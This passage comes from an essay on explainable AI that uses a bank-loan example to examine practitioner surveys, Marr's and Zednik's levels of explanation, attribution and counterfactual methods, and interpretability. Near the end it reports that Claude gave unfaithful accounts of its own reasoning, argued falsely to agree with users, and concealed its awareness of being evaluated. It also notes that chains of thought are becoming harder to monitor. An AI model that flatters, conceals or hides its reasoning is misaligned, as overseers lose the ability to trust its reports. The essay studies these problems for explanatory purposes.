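Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With such a small sample from more than 12,000 answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors on this scale would hardly affect the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they could greatly distort low figures such as the share of papers with a user study. If the model had wrongly said yes for one in ten of the papers without a user study, nearly all of the reported user studies would be mistakes. The reported share was between 9% and 11% at every meeting, which makes random error less likely but doesn't rule out a consistent misreading. Even so, the true share would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that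 user studies are uncommon.

The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same procedure gave nearly 20% at two conferences in neighbouring fields, computer vision and language. The 11% therefore describes the people who build the methods, not everyone who studies explanation.

The second part of the evidence is a questionnaire with 43 respondents. Nine used only models that people can read directly, so Moshkovitz and colleagues based their main results on the other 34, most of them academics. Each described a recent project, and some named several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Despite this range of purposes, 24 of the 34 used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. They mostly chose a method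 because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16), while ten cited rigorous research behind it.

Fifteen respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

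The difficulty with end users is the closest thing here to direct evidence for the argument, because it suggests that information useful to specialists often does not help other people. It could also mean that the explanations were poor for everyone and that the specialists were too confident to notice. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a clearer example from medicine. An explanation may correctly highlight a lesion on a mammogram that the radiologist has already found, but include nothing about risk factors or what to do next. The radiologist learns nothing she can use from it, although a developer might reasonably be pleased to see that the model relies on the right part of the image.

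They answer three objections to their programme. The first is that the field is too young for foundations, since many current methods are broken and it would be better to discard them than build theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which future methods will need too. The second is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now. They accept this but think neglecting principles wastes more effort in the long run. The third is that deep learning succeeded before it had a theory, so XAI might do the same. They make the good point that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions measurably improved, whereas XAI has none.

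Explainable AI has no precise objective overall, though Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanation has one. A field could make progress on one purpose at a time without agreeing on what an explanation is, and they seem to accept this when they reject a single universal benchmark. Their findings are therefore compatible with the case for variety, but do not test it. Researchers who seldom try explanations on people cannot know whether one explanation would serve everyone.

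### Do priorities change with the purpose?

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested part of the argument by asking people what makes an explanation good for different purposes. They surveyed 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Participants rated 12 qualities of explanations on a five-point scale. The experts considered six purposes within one of five applications, such as loan assessment. The crowd workers, who had experience of investing, considered five purposes for an investment tool after training on what the 12 qualities meant.

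The table gives the average ratings from both groups for four qualities and four purposes.

| Purpose | Faithful to the model | Complete | Easy to understand | Helps decide what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the system can do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 3.78 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 | 3.97 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.04 | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 | 3.34 |

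Completeness matters much more to someone auditing a model than to someone using it to make a decision, and roughly the reverse is true of ease of understanding. More complete explanations are usually harder to understand, so no single explanation could do best on both. The effect of purpose on the experts' ratings was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.038).

The type of application made no significant difference. This is in some tension with the manifesto's emphasis on domains, but the test was weak. It had only about seven experts for each application, and the five applications all supported decisions of some kind and did not include a self-driving car.

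People's priorities also had much in common. Faithfulness and openness about the explanation's own limits were both rated above 4 for every purpose and were the two highest-rated criteria overall, followed by communicating the model's uncertainty. Novelty came last. If the bank wrote several explanations, it would have to make all of them accurate and state where they might mislead.

Participants imagined the tasks rather than performing them, and because each person rated several purposes in turn, some may have felt they ought to vary their answers. What people prefer may also differ from what they need. For example, an applicant may ask for a short letter and then miss an error that a longer one would have revealed. The study supports the claim that people want different explanations for different purposes, but it doesn't show whether getting them would help.

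### When audiences' interests conflict

Some people's needs conflict with those of others. A candidate who scores low on a hiring test may want to know why, but Langer and colleagues note that the answer could help future candidates game the test, making it worthless. A bank that explains its lending decisions has the same problem if applicants respond by using a parent's address, but not if they respond by paying their bills on time.

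Explaining a decision can reveal trade secrets even when the formula is withheld. Suppose the bank's letter tells the applicant only that she needed another 10,000 of income or another two years at her address. If both figures are the smallest that would have been enough, a rival who reads the letter learns that the bank counts 10,000 of income as much as two years of residence. With a few more letters, the rival could work out the relative size of all three weights.

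Privacy also limits what an explanation can tell each person. If the bank told the applicant that she resembled three past borrowers who failed to repay, it might reveal something about them. The regulator could properly see their records even though the applicant could not. The bank also could not give everyone the universal sheet, because it contains details of the applicant's own missed payment.

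These conflicts strengthen the conclusion that one explanation cannot serve everyone, because they can arise even when everyone could understand the same explanation. The applicant might easily follow the full formula and still not receive it. A company can therefore claim to have tailored an explanation to its customers when it has tailored it to its own interests. Longo and colleagues warn that an employer could discriminate against applicants while giving them barely plausible explanations. Langer and colleagues would settle such conflicts case by case, by asking which wishes are morally and legally justified. One safeguard would be to let the regulator see both the full record and the explanations that applicants receive. Those explanations could leave things out but should not contradict the record.

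### How much variety is enough?

If differences between people justify different explanations, it is hard to know where to stop. Langer and colleagues list 5 classes of stakeholder and 29 things stakeholders may want, which makes 145 possible pairings. They add prior knowledge, personality, age, workload and stress as further factors, and concede that nobody can anticipate every way the situation might matter. Taken literally, this would require a new explanation for each person on each occasion, and no one could check them all for accuracy.

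Users may find personalised explanations more appealing than experts do. In the study by Liao and colleagues, crowd workers rated personalisation well above the experts, giving it 4.09 out of 5 against the experts' 2.94 for the task of adjusting a system to one's own preferences. The experts preferred explanations that can answer follow-up questions. The two groups may have pictured different things, but the experts' preference suggests that letting people ask for what is missing could avoid the need for endless versions of an explanation.

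Much of the variety is also in the format of explanations, which Longo and colleagues distinguish from their content. A letter in large print or in Polish can state the same facts as the original, so the bank may need many formats but only a few sets of facts.

A reasonable rule would be to add an explanation only when it lets somebody achieve a legitimate purpose that they cannot achieve with the existing ones. Researchers could test this by giving auditors and applicants each other's explanations as well as their own, and setting both groups their usual tasks. Applicants would need their own version for finding an error in their file only if they did worse at it with the auditors' version. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly recommend testing, for each task, whether qualities such as stability or brevity make an explanation more valuable.

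Under this rule, the bank might need three explanations. The applicant would get a letter listing the changes that would have led to approval and the source of the entry about her missed payment. The officer and the manager would share a record of how well the score has predicted repayment, and for whom it has predicted badly. The regulator would get the file and the version of the formula in use on the day of the decision. The manager may want a shorter report than the officer, but the bank would need to write a fourth explanation only if the longer report led her to set a worse pass mark.

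## How do how-questions differ from why-questions?

A careful reader can follow every step of the bank's formula without learning whether people who score 4 tend to repay, because that is a fact about borrowers. The neuroscientist David Marr separated these two kinds of knowledge in his work on vision, and philosophers have since applied his distinction to AI.

### Marr's three levels

*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of Marr's book *Vision* (1982), describes his disappointment with research on single neurons. Physiologists had found cells that respond to particular things, such as a cell in the frog's retina that responds to small dark moving objects and so looks like a bug detector. Marr thought that even if researchers found a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother, they would learn little more than that it existed. They would still not know how the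 brain builds such a cell or why it would need one. He compared this research to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because no one can make sense of a feather's structure without knowing aerodynamics.

He concluded that people need to understand any information-processing machine at three levels, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational, covers what the machine does and why. The cash register adds prices. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr lists rules people find appropriate for a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. According to Marr, these rules define addition, so addition is the right operation.

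The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it applies to them. A register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The bottom level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, and two engineers once built a tic-tac-toe machine from a wooden construction set. Marr stresses that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone can know a lot about one and very little about the next.

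### Zednik's four questions

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) splits the top of Marr's three levels of analysis in two, giving four questions about an AI system. A what-question asks which function f maps input states to output states. A why-question, in his sense, asks which regularity in the world, f′, the function f tracks. A how-question asks for the intermediate states and steps, and a where-question asks which hardware carries them out.

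The idea of f′ comes from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, who argues in *Marr on computational-level theories* that a function suits its task when relations inside the system resemble relations outside it. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) gives an example from the brainstem. A network there turns signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position by integrating, or adding up the velocity over time. This operation is f. The distance the eye travels is also its velocity added up over time, and this relation is f′. The match explains why the network integrates. If it multiplied the signals instead, the eyes would point at the wrong place.

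For a loan, f′ is a looser regularity, because no law of physics connects addresses with repayment. The bank's formula tracks a regularity if people with higher incomes, fewer missed payments and longer stays at one address repay more often, in roughly the proportions that the weights imply. The table applies the four questions to the refused applicant and shows which of the six roles from Tomsett and colleagues Zednik matches to each question.

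| Question | Answer for the refused applicant | Who mostly asks it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | An income of 3 (in tens of thousands), 1 missed payment and 1 year give a score of 4 | Operators |
| Why? | Whether income, missed payments and time at an address go with repayment | Executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects |
| How? | The system reaches 6, then 3, then 4 | Creators |
| Where? | On a particular server | Creators, and sometimes examiners and the people whose data it holds |

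Zednik also uses the example of a loan system. Operators need to know what the system takes in and gives out, because a clerk who types a date of birth in the wrong format will get a meaningless result. The executor who receives an output of 0.794 has to know that it indicates a high financial risk. Creators need to know the steps between input and output. Zednik imagines a network that combines an applicant's details into hidden categories resembling character traits, such as "foolhardy". Engineers would have to find these categories before they could change the network's decisions. Hardware matters to engineers who use specialised chips, and it can matter to an applicant if the bank keeps her data in another country under different laws.

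Zednik's most useful conclusion is that many people need to look at the environment in which a system learned and works, and may not need to look inside the system at all. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. In its training photographs, the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. To understand the mistake, an officer would have to know about the photographs as well as the network. f′ is loosely defined here, because Zednik allows a why-question to concern either the photographs, where the link between clouds and enemy tanks was real, or the battlefield, where it was absent.

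Zednik matches roles to questions too neatly. He puts the applicant among those who ask why, and he thinks European data law entitles her to that kind of answer but not to answers about what the system does. Yet when she learns that an income of 40,000 would have got her the loan, she learns the value of f for a different input, which answers a what-question. Zednik also first says that examiners ask why, but in his conclusion he groups them with creators as people who ask how. An auditor may well need both kinds of answer, which fits Suresh and colleagues' objection to sorting people by role.

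### Two ways to reach a score of 4

Suppose the bank runs its formula on two systems. The first adds the three weighted terms in turn, so the applicant's running total goes from 6 to 3 to 4. The second starts with years − 3 × missed payments, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, and then adds 2 × income to get −2 + 6 = 4. Both systems give every applicant the same score, so what-questions about them have the same answers, but how-questions have different answers because only the second system computes −2 as an intermediate step.

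The difference can matter when something breaks. Suppose a fault made both systems store any negative number as 0. The first system never reaches a negative number for this applicant, so it still gives her 4 and the bank refuses her. The second replaces −2 with 0, adds 6 and approves her. An engineer who knew only the formula couldn't explain why one system had failed and the other hadn't. Marr wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways, and he used evidence from psychology to rule out one of his own proposals about how the brain combines the images from two eyes.

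Real neural networks raise the same problem. Claude's two-path method of adding 36 and 59 gives the same answer as the schoolbook method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem is a common motive for mechanistic interpretability, since many algorithms can usually do the same task, and a network's success doesn't reveal which one it uses.

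Researchers have also disagreed about how networks perform modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to people describing the networks at different levels. The circuits differ but share a more abstract solution. The paper calls this solution an algorithm, but places it at Marr's computational level. The distinction between "what" and "how" seems to depend partly on how coarsely someone describes the steps.

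Neither of the bank's systems shows whether years at an address predict repayment. To find out, the bank would have to compare borrowers with the same income and payment record who had lived at their addresses for different lengths of time. If recent movers repaid just as often as people who had stayed for three years, the extra points for a longer stay would not reflect a higher chance of repayment. Both systems would still award them, and an engineer who inspected every step would find no fault.

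The same is true of the entries in the applicant's file. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal signal, from its content, the thing outside that the signal stands for. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" for both. At the bank, the vehicle is a 1 stored in the field for missed payments, and the content is that the applicant missed a payment. If the entry is wrong, both systems will still process the 1 correctly.

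### Five meanings of "why"

Zednik's "why" is narrower than both the everyday word and Marr's. Marr's cash register adds because people accept certain rules about what a bill should come to. Those rules are a standard, whereas f′ in the loan example is only a pattern in how borrowers behave. Zednik says an examiner should determine whether a risk assessment is legitimate or whether the system discriminates by associating a foreign place of birth with high risk. If foreign-born borrowers in the bank's records did fail to repay more often, a model that penalised foreign birth would reflect a real pattern, but the examiner would still have to decide whether the penalty was lawful.

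Bechtel and Shagrir complain that most commentators on Marr's top level, the computational level, discuss only what a system computes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, likewise equates this level with the input-output function.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, still ask why a model behaves as it does, but look for the answer in its training objective. Language models learn by predicting the next word or part of a word, so they are likely to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But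 the case shows researchers can explain a strange error, and even predict it, without looking inside the model. Their answer is also not an f′ of the kind the task calls for. The model should track the number of letters, and its training history helps explain why it sometimes fails to.

When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she could mean at least five things.

| Sense of "why" | What she may be asking | Where an answer would start |
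|---|---|---|
| Cause | Which facts about me produced the score of 4? | Her income, missed payment and one year at her address |
| Contrast | Why me and not my neighbour, who earns the same and moved in when I did? | The neighbour has no missed payments and scored 7 |
| Training history | How did a missed payment come to cost 3 points? | The past records or staff judgements behind the weight |
| Purpose | What is the bank trying to achieve by counting years at an address? | The bank's wish to lend to people who will repay |
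| Justification | Why is it acceptable to refuse me over one missed payment? | Reasons that she or a regulator could accept or dispute |

A contrastive question compares what happened with an alternative, which philosophers call a foil. Here the foil is the neighbour's approval. If the applicant had instead compared herself with her sister, who also missed a payment but earns 40,000, the right answer would have been income, even though the facts about the applicant and the formula would have been the same.

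A truthful answer to a why-question in one sense can be useless to someone who is asking it in another. The officer may truthfully tell the applicant that the bank counts years at an address to limit its losses. If she moved only because her landlord sold the flat, she may accept that this is the bank's purpose and still think the rule unfair. Zednik's f′ would help her argue that it is unfair, since a rule that fails to predict repayment serves no purpose for the bank and is hard to justify. Even if the rule does predict repayment, the bank still needs a further argument that it is fair.

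### Yao's four types of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, divides explanations by what they would help someone change. Yao adds a social level to Marr's three, covering the role that a system fills and what people expect of anyone or anything in that role. Explanations can then concern either the mechanism or its social setting, and either a particular case or a general pattern. This gives four types:

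- Diagnostic-explanations identify what in the model contributed to a particular output, such as the 3 points the applicant lost for her missed payment.
- Expectation-explanations describe the model's general behaviour. Another year at the same address always adds exactly 1 point, for example, whatever the applicant earns.
- Explication-explanations make an output understandable to the person who receives it, as a plainly worded letter might.
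- Role-explanations deal with whether the model belongs in its position. At the bank, one would cover whether a formula should be refusing people at all and which member of staff can overrule it.

Yao argues that no type can replace the others. Checking that a doctor wrote a prescription establishes that they had the authority to write it, but they may still have prescribed the wrong drug. But the types can depend on each other. A letter that the applicant finds clear will mislead her if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Yao also compares much of current XAI to recovering the flight recorder after an air crash. Investigators need the recorder, but they also examine the crew, the maintenance and the operating rules, and they recommend changes.

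Yao and Zednik both want people to look beyond the model, Zednik at regularities in the world and Yao at the institutions around the system. As a result, each leaves something out. Yao treats Marr's computational level as the task a model performs, such as classifying images, so none of Yao's four types clearly covers whether years at an address indicate repayment. Zednik's four questions don't clearly cover who can overrule the formula.

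Explication also seems different in kind from the other three types. An applicant could understand a diagnosis, a general pattern or a defence of the bank's policy well or badly, so clarity looks more like a quality that all explanations should have than a separate type. Yao nearly concedes this by treating accuracy and understanding as separate tests. The five senses of "why" are probably more helpful for working out what the applicant is asking, while Yao's types are better suited to deciding whether the bank should repair the model, rewrite the letter or change who has the final say.

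### Would a complete account of how be enough?

One might object that "why" is only a vague way of asking how, and that a complete account of the mechanism would leave nothing to explain. Bechtel and Abrahamsen write in *Explanation* that biologists "explain why by explaining how". For example, cells make ATP, a molecule that stores energy from food, in a limited ratio to the oxygen they use. A law stating this ratio would describe it without explaining it. The ratio is limited because the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the chain of reactions.

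This is right about many causal questions. If someone asks why the faulty second system approved an applicant who should have scored 4, the answer is that it stored −2 as 0, and studying borrowers would not add to that explanation.

It is always possible to give a complete but crude account of how a neural network produces an output, by recording every computation it performs on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a proof that the input produces the output. They accept it as a valid explanation but not a good one, mainly because it is no simpler than the network. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), places it at Marr's lowest level. Zednik would probably also find it an unsatisfactory answer to a how-question, since he thinks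 that citing individual weights is rarely useful.

The complete record of the work the bank's first system did on the applicant is only three short sums, and it contains nothing about whether people who have recently moved repay their loans. So researchers would need more than a shorter version, contrary to what a defender of the objection might reply.

The defender might then enlarge the mechanism to include the staff who chose the weights and the borrowers who did or did not repay. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would have some sympathy with this, because they think biologists must look outside a mechanism as well as inside it. For example, yeast ferments only with glucose and without oxygen, and such outside conditions often turn out to be part of a larger mechanism. Bechtel and Shagrir similarly hold that explaining why a function needs computing "requires looking outside the mechanism".

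An account of the loan on this scale would cover the history of the weights, the aims of the staff and the link between addresses and repayment. It would answer most why-questions, but only because it included facts from well outside the model. The applicant would still need someone to pick out the one fact that distinguishes her case from her neighbour's. The account could also explain in full how the bank came to set the penalty for a missed payment at 3 points without justifying that penalty.

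## Which questions do current methods answer?

Suppose the bank put its formula inside a sealed program that accepts an applicant's details and returns a score. An engineer who had never seen the weights could still apply the standard methods to the refused applicant's score of 4. The methods would give different results, which could all be correct because they answer different questions.

### Feature attribution

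Relative to a baseline of zero, the applicant's income added 6 to her score, her missed payment subtracted 3 and her year at her address added 1. But nobody at the bank would compare her with someone with no income and no time at any address. A more natural comparison is the average applicant, who earns 40,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for three years. That applicant scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 11.

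| Input | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 30,000 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |
| Years at address | 3 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 3) = −2 |

Adding the three contributions to 11 gives 4. Under the same formula, her income was the largest item in her favour when measured from zero, but it counts against her when measured from the average applicant. The first set of numbers shows what her score consists of, and the second shows what separates it from the average applicant's. If she asks why the bank approved her neighbour, who earns the same and moved in when she did, she needs a third set, with −3 for the missed payment and 0 for the other two inputs. An attribution is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what comparison it is based on.

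SHAP can calculate the figures in the table without access to the weights. The program starts with the average applicant's details, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. The order makes no difference with the bank's formula, but it matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank took a further 2 points from anyone who had both missed a payment and spent less than two years at their address, which would lower the refused applicant's score to 2. The program would record the extra penalty against whichever of those two inputs it replaced second. SHAP averages over every possible order, so the two inputs share the penalty, and the contributions become −2 for income, −4 for the missed payment and −3 for the address. Three inputs allow only eight combinations of old and new values, but thirty allow more than a billion, so programs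 often estimate the averages from a sample.

LIME fits its weighted sum to altered copies of the application, counting the copies that most resemble the original more heavily. Given the bank's scores, it would recover the weights 2, −3 and 1. Recovering them is harder if the sealed program returns only "approve" or "refuse". Suppose the copies differ from the applicant only in income, and by no more than 5,000. Their scores run from 3 to 5, the program refuses all of them, and LIME gives income a weight of zero. If the copies range up to 50,000, the program approves some of them and income gets a positive weight. Someone who sees the zero without knowing how far the copies ranged could easily conclude that income is irrelevant.

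Zednik warns that such approximations hold only for a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the model. He also mentions LORE, a related method that fits rules instead of a sum. A rule would suit this case better: an applicant with one missed payment and one year at her address needs at least 40,000.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works only on neural networks and similar systems, because it uses their internal connections. It starts from the output and moves backwards, dividing each unit's value among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied. For example, the second of the bank's two systems from earlier first computes years − 3 × missed payments and then adds the income term. The method divides the output of 4 into +6 for income and −2 for the intermediate result. It then divides the −2 into +1 for the year at her address and −3 for the missed payment,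 which gives the same contributions as counting from zero. In an image network, every pixel gets a number, and the program displays the numbers as a heatmap.

Newer tools still borrow from relevance propagation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that uses it to read out more accurately the concepts a language model represents partway through its computation. They present the work as preliminary.

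Attributions are most obviously useful for finding errors. In Zednik's example, an operator who sees a risk score that looks too high can start by checking the inputs that contributed most. If the bank's loan officer typed 3,000 instead of 30,000, the applicant's income would contribute −7.4 compared with the average, and he would know to check the income field. Developers can use heatmaps to find parts of an image that a model ignores and doesn't need. Attackers can use the same information to fool the model with small changes to the parts that matter most.

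A harder problem arises when people use attributions to learn about the world. Suppose that repayment depends on a borrower's regular pay and has no connection with one-off bonuses. The bank records total pay for the past year, including bonuses, and also lists bonuses separately, so a model trained on its records can subtract the bonus from the total to recover regular pay. It might learn to add 2 points for each 10,000 of total pay and subtract 2 points for each 10,000 of bonus. An applicant who received 50,000, including a bonus of 10,000, would then get the same score as one who received 40,000 and no bonus, as they should. The first applicant's extra 10,000 of total pay adds 2 points, and the bonus subtracts 2.

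Statisticians call an input like the bonus a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome itself but improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. The contribution of −2 accurately describes what the model does, but a manager who took it to mean that people with bonuses are less likely to repay would be wrong. A more precise attribution method would not fix this error. He would have to compare the records of borrowers with and without bonuses. Anyone using a model to learn what makes a surgeon good could make the same mistake.

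### Counterfactual explanations

The contributions show that the applicant scored 7 points less than average, but she was only 2 points short of the pass mark. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would close this smaller gap. To find one, a program repeatedly alters her details and reruns the model, looking for the smallest change that brings approval. Any one of three single-input changes would be enough: an income of 40,000 (giving a score of 6), no missed payment (7) or three years at her address (6).

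An extra 5,000 combined with one more year would also bring her to 6. To decide which change is smallest, the program needs a way to compare money with time. It could measure each change against how much applicants usually differ. If their incomes typically differ by 20,000 and their stays by two years, an extra 10,000 is half a typical difference and two more years is a whole one, so the program would report the income change. With another way of comparing the changes, it could give her different advice based on the same formula.

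These statements are true of the formula, but they may not be reliable predictions about her life. Suppose she finds a job that pays 40,000, moves to be near it and applies again. Her score is now 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, and the bank refuses her a second time. The program had changed her income in the file without changing her address. To give her sound advice, the bank would need to know how her circumstances affect one another as well as how the formula treats them.

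Counterfactuals suit the affected person because they are short and require no knowledge of the model. An examiner can use them too, for instance by changing only an applicant's place of birth to see whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision depends on place of birth. If it doesn't, the decision may still depend on something correlated with place of birth, such as the district where the applicant lives.

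A counterfactual answers a what-question in Zednik's sense. It also answers one contrastive why-question, namely why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her. It does not explain why the pass mark is 6, and whether it helps her challenge the decision is a separate question.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Counterfactuals can't distinguish the bank's two systems, because both give every applicant the same score. An engineer who wants to know which one is running has to examine the intermediate steps. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) compares this work to how biologists study mechanisms. Researchers break a network's task into smaller operations, find the parts that carry them out and, if they can, rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned. They look for features, which are properties that the network registers and a person can recognise,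 and circuits, which are connected groups of parts that turn some features into others.

One of Rabiza's two main examples is a study that Cammarata and others at OpenAI published in 2021. They traced the connections leading to neurons that respond to curves in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Early neurons picked out simple stripes, later ones combined these into lines, and the next combined the lines into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account. The hand-built curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is unusually strong evidence for the account, because the hand-built detectors would probably not have worked if it had left out an important step.

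Researchers studying language models have often looked for features in combinations of neurons. Rabiza's other example is Anthropic's work with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a list of neuron signals using a few features from a much longer list. From a layer of 512 neurons, it extracted more than 4,000 features, including one for Hebrew text and one for legal language. The approach then had problems with larger models. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different results when they mapped the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

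Cammarata now thinks that researchers can often skip this step and read the neurons directly. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model than GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi admires the work but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

To find out which procedure a network follows, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe or diagnostic classifier, to read information from the network's internal signals. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and others of networks that work out expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). Two possible procedures both give the final answer, −1. A network could finish the innermost brackets first, so that it should hold −1 after reading the 3, or it could remove brackets as it goes and keep a running total, which should be 6 at that point. The probes gave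 results closer to the running total.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore sets three conditions that a signal must meet to represent something. The signal must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and changing the signal must be able to make the model mistake one case for another. The 1 in the bank's field for missed payments meets all three. Across applicants, it generally goes with having missed a payment. Changing it to 0 raises the refused applicant's score from 4 to 7. If 1 is entered in her neighbour's file, the formula scores him as though he had missed a payment, lowering his score from 7 to 4.

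An intervention changes a signal inside a model to see what happens. In 2025 Anthropic used this method to study why Claude makes things up. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the researchers found a mechanism that by default makes Claude decline to answer when it lacks enough information. A feature that marks something as known switches this mechanism off. When the researchers activated the feature for something Claude didn't know, it invented an answer. This is good evidence that the feature can cause false answers, because the researchers produced the effect on purpose. It does not show how many of Claude's everyday mistakes have this cause.

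Checking outputs alone can miss errors in a mechanistic explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy* calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match too. An engineer who says that the bank's second system goes from 6 to 3 to 4 will predict every applicant's score correctly but be wrong about the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a real case in which two teams proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

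Methods can also produce convincing results when there is nothing of interest to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis indicated that activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues report that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

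Some of those explanations may be accurate. If the bank had chosen its three weights at random, the table would still correctly show the contributions to the applicant's score. But a neat explanation would not show that the model had learned something about borrowers. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates, testing them against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain they are. A simple precaution is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the result looks just as good.

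Engineers are most likely to benefit from mechanistic work, since they can change a part once they know what it does. Zednik describes how Bau and others found the units that produce trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning those units off removed the trees without spoiling the rest of the picture. Rabiza hopes that simplified accounts of a mechanism could also serve other people. He accepts that researchers still need to test this with different stakeholders, and that even these accounts often require some technical knowledge.

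*A Mathematical Philosophy* restricts mechanistic interpretability to the model itself, which excludes the rest of the system that makes the decision. If the bank refuses everyone on a blacklist before the model runs, the model's circuits won't explain those refusals.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

Anyone can ask a language model to explain itself and get an answer in ordinary words. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a language model, which refused the applicant and wrote that her missed payment was the reason. The explanation is plausible, because a lender might well refuse someone for that reason. It is faithful only if the missed payment led the model to refuse her. The explanation would be just as plausible if the model had refused her because of her surname.

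The bank could check the model's explanation by submitting her application again, first without the missed payment and then with a different surname. If the model still refused her without the missed payment but approved her under another surname, the bank would know that the explanation was misleading. It would have to submit each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The model's explanation helps the bank decide what to test, but the evidence comes from the tests.

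Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was plausible but unfaithful. According to Inc. Russia, the same research also found that Claude sometimes constructs believable but logically faulty arguments to agree with a user. A reader who judged such an argument only by how reasonable it sounded could miss the faulty logic.

An account can also mislead by omission. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model with their method of translating internal states into words. In some cases, the model's internal states indicated that it was being evaluated, but it never mentioned this in its answers. Other methods supported the finding.

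The translations need checking as well. Training rewards the two copies of the model, the describer and the rebuilder, for rebuilding the internal signals accurately, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions that a human reader would understand correctly. If one bank clerk describes customers' files, another reconstructs them from the descriptions, and both use "tall" to mean a missed payment, they can reconstruct every file perfectly and still mislead anyone else who reads the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which suggests that the copies didn't develop such a private code on a large scale, but the possibility is a good reason to confirm important findings by other means.

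Written reasoning may also be getting less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, even an accurate chain of thought will leave more out.

### Seven questions about a spam filter

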